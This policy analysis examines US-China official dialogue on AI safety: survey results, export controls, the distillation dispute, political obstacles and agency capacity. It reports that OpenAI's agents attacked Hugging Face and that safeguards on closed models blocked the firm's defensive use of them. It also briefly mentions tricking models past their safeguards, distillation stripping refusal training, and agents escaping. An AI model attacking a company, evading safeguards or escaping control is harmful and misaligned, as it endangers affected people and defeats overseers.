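Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked two groups which topics an official AI dialogue should take up. One group had seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other had six people from track 2 dialogues or AI safety work. Both groups rated 12 topics. Kimmel took some of these from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

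Each topic received two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility and one for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, given the many ways American-Chinese talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined the scores:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks
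- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Three of these overlap so much that a single meeting about terrorists and biological weapons would cover much of each. Kimmel thinks they did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about it. They gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software, more than a 50% chance of productive talks. The track 2 group gave higher feasibility scores on nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent. Software repair is not among the four leading topics, so the respondents may have thought it achievable but less important.

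Different experiences probably explain much of the disagreement. Former officials have seen Beijing suspend talks over Taiwan and leave a crisis line unanswered, while track 2 participants have seen their Chinese colleagues return for repeated rounds of talks. The officials' experience is more relevant to whether governments can cooperate, although most of it did not involve AI.

Thirteen people are too few to rank the topics reliably. If one former official changed a score from 2 to 5, that group's average would rise by more than 0.4 points, and the same change in the smaller group would add half a point. Either could easily reorder topics with similar scores. The difference in optimism is more convincing because it recurs across nearly all the topics, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since a generally pessimistic person will give low scores to everything and their 12 ratings are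 therefore not independent.

The sample was also narrow, since it came largely from Kimmel's own contacts and none of the former officials had worked for the Chinese government. The survey is useful as a list of subjects that some experienced people would try first, and as a warning that good conversations between experts may make official talks look easier than they are.

### Criticisms and replies

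A common complaint is that the participants have no power. When a journalist asked the Brookings-Tsinghua panel in 2025 how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, Schneider replied that nobody there could speak for either military. R. David Edelman, another American participant, sees this as an advantage because it gives governments "total deniability", so experts can explore an idea without embarrassing anyone. He adds that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of talks or 50-page studies.

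That gives officials a good reason to listen, but not to act. At an October 2026 event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, stressed that an official dialogue is needed because in China it provides a "green light from the top". American participants have a related problem. Kahl served under Biden, and talking to his old colleagues over a beer is less useful once they have left government too.

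Critics also say the Chinese experts are not independent. Tsinghua is a state university, and the Party co-hosts the track 1.5 forum. According to the Carnegie Endowment, several Chinese institutions launched a network in February 2025 that calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Experts who represent that network abroad are hard to classify as independent.

Some Americans accept this and try to use it. The former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes that somebody at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans, and welcomes it because an intelligence report is a fast way to reach Beijing. This makes sense when the Americans want to explain how a weapon could fail, but it doesn't help them judge whether the replies are candid.

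Chinese participants don't seem to always follow a script. At the 2025 event, they disagreed with one another about how soon AI might match human abilities in general. During a discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons at an earlier meeting, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that meant "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The Americans learned more about the disagreement from this ugly exchange than they would have from a prepared statement on safety.

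The last objection is that talks can become a substitute for action. Kimmel describes sceptics who think Beijing benefits from long discussions because these preserve the status quo, and adds that both governments may want to look responsible without changing much. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, argues that for now the most important steps are those each country takes at home.

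Sheehan's argument is compatible with holding the talks, because experts can take home a better way of testing a model even if the governments agree on nothing. The meetings also cost little. They would do harm if a government used them as an excuse to postpone rules for its own companies, but the gaps in American and Chinese testing have obvious domestic causes. A bigger worry is that good work will go unused. According to an article on China-US Focus, the most productive talks on military AI will probably stay in track 2, since the two governments are unlikely to negotiate a treaty soon. In that case, the experts may finish their standard for investigating accidents, but neither military will have to follow it.

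## What stands in the way politically?

The United States is trying to hold back China's AI industry while asking China to cooperate on AI safety. This conflict did not stop the two governments from meeting in the autumn of 2026, though it may well have limited what they were willing to discuss. A crisis over Taiwan could still end the meetings. In both countries, the people who can test frontier models seldom have the authority to make commitments about them.

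### Chips

Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, the purpose is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power frontier models need, for civilian as well as military uses.

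The United States has both loosened and tightened its export controls on chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. At the end of May its Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they also need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

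The remote-access rule of November 2026 closes that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

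12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is a low limit. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, so 760 H100s would need more than ten years to finish it. The rule therefore also affects companies that rent chips mainly to answer their customers' questions. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

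John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that American chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy". China's Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

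### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses its answers, and sometimes the reasoning behind them, as training examples.

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT and other American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also described "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that lets customers in China get around the American companies' geographic restrictions.

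The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but the figures alone can't show that. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share. However, developers often use such examples late in training, when a small amount of good reasoning can improve a model a lot.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry answered more fully, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. It had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, and it argued that treating distillation as an attack was therefore a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

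Neither government objects to distillation itself, since the American agencies also call it legitimate and useful. The dispute is about permission. The publisher's licence usually allows a startup to distil a Chinese open-weight model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. The Chinese reply is a good objection to the word "attack", but it doesn't answer the complaint about disguised accounts.

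The dispute also bears on safety, because a model trained on another model's answers can acquire some of that model's abilities without its filters or its training to refuse dangerous requests. Officials comparing safeguards could discuss this risk without first settling who had copied whom.

### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said complying would require it to switch off both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government worried that foreign adversaries and non-state groups could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards, according to the Asia Society. It lifted the controls on 30 June after a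 Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users.

The order shut out British and Japanese customers too, so it was not aimed at China in particular. The Asia Society suggests that the order may have pushed other countries to consider Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off.

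The order matters to the dialogue mainly because it shows how far Washington is from giving a rival's testers access to the best American models. Even allies can't count on such access. Chen and Li cite a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing before release. An agreement that relied on Chinese experts testing unreleased American models would have almost no chance at present.

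### Can the governments keep these disputes out of safety talks?

Kimmel advises leaving export controls to the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them. Xiao makes a related suggestion about timing, that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Events that autumn put both ideas to the test:

| American measure | China's answer | Next contact |
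|---|---|---|
| 8 September: distillation advisory | Countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies | 20 September: talks in New York. By 26 September, both governments had announced the dialogue and incident channel. |
| October: a ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies, and sanctions over trade secrets | A protest, with a request to make good use of the AI dialogue | 10 November: Bessent describes plans to exchange testing practices. |
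| 16 November: remote-access rule | Countermeasures if Washington persists | 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. |

The October sanctions targeted five companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington revoke the measures and, in the same sentence, said it hoped Washington would use the dialogue. The ministry did not make the dialogue conditional on an end to the sanctions.

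Washington thus ignored Xiao's advice repeatedly, and the contacts continued. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted in November that Beijing's latest threat came only days before a summit, which then went ahead in a friendly mood. This is fairly good evidence that the two governments can keep meeting during a dispute over technology, but much weaker evidence that they can cooperate during one. A meeting requires little of either government, and there is no public record of experts comparing tests under the new dialogue. China may also retaliate later, perhaps when the deadline for data centres passes in February.

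A bigger problem with Kimmel's advice is that there are hardly two channels to separate, since Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the contacts on AI. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the National Security Council. When Bessent proposes cooperation on safety, He Lifeng knows that the Treasury has just helped write a rule against Chinese AI companies. The governments could still separate the work at a lower level by giving the AI agenda to technical staff who have no say over chips.

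How well this works depends on the subject. Chips have nothing to do with whether a model helps terrorists make a virus, or with a warning that an AI agent has escaped. Access to closed models is harder to separate, because one side's safety test may look to the other like an attempt to steal technology. A limit on training can't be separated from chips. If the two governments agreed to slow down, China would want to know whether it was accepting a permanent disadvantage in computing power. So Kimmel's advice suits the governments' current modest agenda, but not a bargain over the pace of AI development.

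### What each side suspects

American critics doubt that China means what it promises. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) warns against expecting that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails will meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He would judge a summit by whether China carries out its earlier promises, and points to its slow purchases of American soybeans after the May summit. He also argues that stability should mean an end to Chinese coercion, because continued meetings that restrain only Washington would suit Beijing. Other critics go further and say that Beijing wants long negotiations to delay American action.

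The United States kept adding AI restrictions throughout the autumn, so if Beijing hoped that the dialogue would prevent them, it was disappointed. The critics have a better case that talks could delay American support for Taiwan. Harding notes that a White House review is holding up an arms package for the island worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump has called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If good relations with Beijing can delay those weapons, talks that improve relations may add to the delay even when nobody mentions Taiwan.

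Harding's point about verification is strong for any promise that would make the United States hold back, but it matters less for exchanging information, because Washington can learn something useful even from an insincere partner. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that she then asked how the United States could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", if it shut itself out. Her argument may reassure American sceptics, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it a new reason to avoid dialogue.

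Chinese critics believe the United States uses safety and security as excuses to contain China. Chen and Li report that in September China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking "a monopoly over computing power", and Kimmel cites a claim in Chinese state media that Washington has conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Some other countries share the concern. At the UN Security Council, also in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

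American officials have given these critics plenty to cite. On the day the distillation advisory came out, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He was due to discuss AI with He Lifeng 12 days later. Morrison Foerster's description of the chip controls also supports the Chinese complaint, because it includes civilian models among the targets.

Still, containing China with chip controls is different from containing it through safety talks. The public American proposals are an alert channel, an exchange of testing practices, and companies policing themselves against cyberattacks. All of them would apply to American companies too, and none would reduce China's supply of chips. Beijing would have better grounds for suspicion if Washington proposed restrictions on open-weight models, because those would mostly affect Chinese companies.

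The Chinese objection to standards set by Washington alone is easier to meet. The two sides could draft definitions together, although doing so would take longer than starting from an American text.

Suspicion can also make a technical request look political. Chinese researchers, in an example from the Asia Society, argue that they can't properly assess a model without access to it. In Washington this can sound like an attempt to obtain American technology, and even a researcher with purely scientific reasons could be unable to prove it. Meanwhile, American companies work closely with their government, which makes them look to Beijing like part of the national security system.

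### When another crisis stops the talks

China has repeatedly suspended useful talks to protest about something else. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, it broke off several military and law enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change. Kimmel adds that China pulled back sharply after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and the aircraft collision in 2001. The United States does this too, as when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon.

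Economic talks have survived better. China's list of suspensions in 2022 left out trade and finance. In November 1999, six months after the embassy bombing, the two governments reached a deal on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which Beijing had wanted for years. Most of the suspended talks resumed when the leaders decided they should. Biden and Xi revived the climate talks when they met in November 2022, but the main military talks did not resume until their next meeting a year later. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that China prefers to suspend talks that Washington values more than Beijing does.

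By that standard, an AI dialogue would be an easy target. The United States proposed the alert system, and China would lose little at first by walking away. Placing the AI talks under the economic consultations might therefore protect them, since neither government wants to break off the consultations. It also exposes the talks to tariff disputes, but in the past these have done less damage than crises over Taiwan. The arms package is an obvious danger, because Beijing would probably look for something to suspend if Trump approved it.

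Elections can also end a channel. The Geneva talks on AI did not outlast the Biden administration, and the Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them instead of a technical institution. Some evidence supports this, since the government's model-testing institute survived the change of president, under the new name CAISI, while the State Department's position for emerging technology did not. But Trump's administration had little interest in the talks at first and would probably have dropped them whoever ran them.

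The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing that incident warnings will continue even if they suspend all other meetings. China could still break that promise in a crisis, but it would have to do so openly, which is harder than not scheduling a meeting.

### Politics at home

Trump's public statements and his government's diplomacy don't fit together well. On the morning of 24 September, before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A day later the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel. He had also written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, while his administration set up a nominally voluntary review of new models that was forceful in practice.

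Trump mostly objects to global rules and to slowing AI development. Euronews reports that in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Exchanging warnings with one other government would neither create global rules nor slow development, so it conflicts with his position less than it seems to. But because of his statements, an official negotiating something more ambitious, such as a shared capability threshold, can't be sure that the president will support it.

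Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The change of control is unlikely to help China get more chips, since many Democrats also support the chip controls. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny of how the administration handles chip smuggling to China. In September, Congress was already considering several bills to limit chip sales, according to Harding.

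Such a law could simplify the safety talks in one respect. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the September summit. If Congress wrote the controls into law, Trump could no longer offer to relax them, and Chinese negotiators would have less reason to hold back on safety in the hope of getting chips. But they might also decide that they had nothing to gain from the talks.

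American companies are divided as well. At the Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He wanted governments to add ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Altman's statement about slowing down is awkward for Bessent, who had argued two weeks earlier that the United States can't pause because China won't.

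Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that he worries most about a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg points out that rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and that not all of the industry supports Amodei and Altman. Nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, according to Chen and Li. Because American companies disagree about open-weight models, Washington would struggle to negotiate over them on the industry's behalf. A ban on help with biological weapons, or a duty to report escaped agents, would divide the companies much less.

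In China the difficulty is that outsiders don't know what the government wants. Xi regularly says that AI must stay under human control, and he made safety one of four themes in his July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. But Xiao, who works in Beijing and generally supports the talks, writes that the government has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives. As a result, many of the proposals come from the United States, which helps create the American-defined agenda that Chinese experts object to.

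Beijing may have good reasons for being vague. A government that publishes its aims gives the other side something to bargain over, and Chinese ministries may not agree among themselves. Beijing could still publish a short list of subjects without weakening its position. Its AI Safety Governance Framework already mentions the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so a list based on that document would not commit it to anything new.

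### Who can test and who can decide

The Asia Society argues that disorganised governments may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. A serious agreement on model testing needs technical staff, security agencies, industrial policy, diplomats and political leaders, and in neither country does one institution bring all of these together. These are the main participants:

| Job | United States | China |
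|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and other institutes |
| Cyber defence and intelligence | NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security |
| Rules and industrial policy | Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry, the planning commission NDRC |
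| Negotiating | Treasury, State Department | Commerce Ministry, foreign ministry |
| Deciding | Trump, advised by the National Security Council | Xi, advised by senior Party figures such as Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang |

On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models but can't stop a release. It is also politically vulnerable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, a company then in a dispute with the administration. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024, but in a Top Secret setting, so its experts can't share much of what they know with Chinese counterparts. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff for this work.

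China has no agency like CAISI. The closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, supported by senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. If CAISI proposed a joint test, CnAISDA would have to find a member to run it, and that member would need a ministry's approval before committing.

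One possible partner, the Beijing Academy of AI, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The academy has helped to convene scientists from both countries, but its listing would make its attendance at an official meeting awkward. The trade restriction therefore affects who can take part in safety work, even when chips are not under discussion.

China's formal negotiators also have limited power. The foreign ministry can discuss principles but can't direct the military or the agencies that regulate AI. The Commerce Ministry controls some exports, but more powerful bodies can overrule it. The Asia Society pays particular attention to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who has a senior role on the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. A warning about a dangerous model would probably reach Xi faster through the Cyberspace Administration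 than through trade officials, which is another reason to include that agency in the incident channel.

How much this disorganisation matters depends on what the governments are trying to do. Biden and Xi didn't need a model-testing agency to agree that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons, because the agreement didn't involve testing models. A shared threshold for biological misuse would be impossible without such an agency. But governments are disorganised partly because they give the issue low priority. Xi could quickly name a lead agency, and Trump could order CAISI to join the talks. If neither has done so a year from now, the reason will probably be a lack of interest or trust, which reorganising agencies won't fix.

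Some first steps would be easy. Xiao suggests that the relevant agencies name emergency contacts now and build something more formal later. He would also like a joint technical group to meet regularly. Kimmel recommends that the US government ask companies and researchers for written advice, as it did after the May summit for its new trade board with China. The Asia Society will watch whether Beijing sends Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which would suggest that China wanted a technical conversation.

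The experts also have to feel safe enough to travel. Xiao says that researchers need to be able to join good-faith discussions without making their future trips or academic exchanges harder. For Americans, the more serious fear is detention. Soon after the May summit, China detained Min Zin, an American researcher on Southeast Asia who, according to Harding, was attending a conference at the Chinese government's invitation. The case had nothing to do with AI, but an American who tests models for dangerous abilities would think about it before accepting an invitation to Beijing. Xiao's proposal to meet online or in third countries would largely solve this problem without requiring either government to change its other policies.
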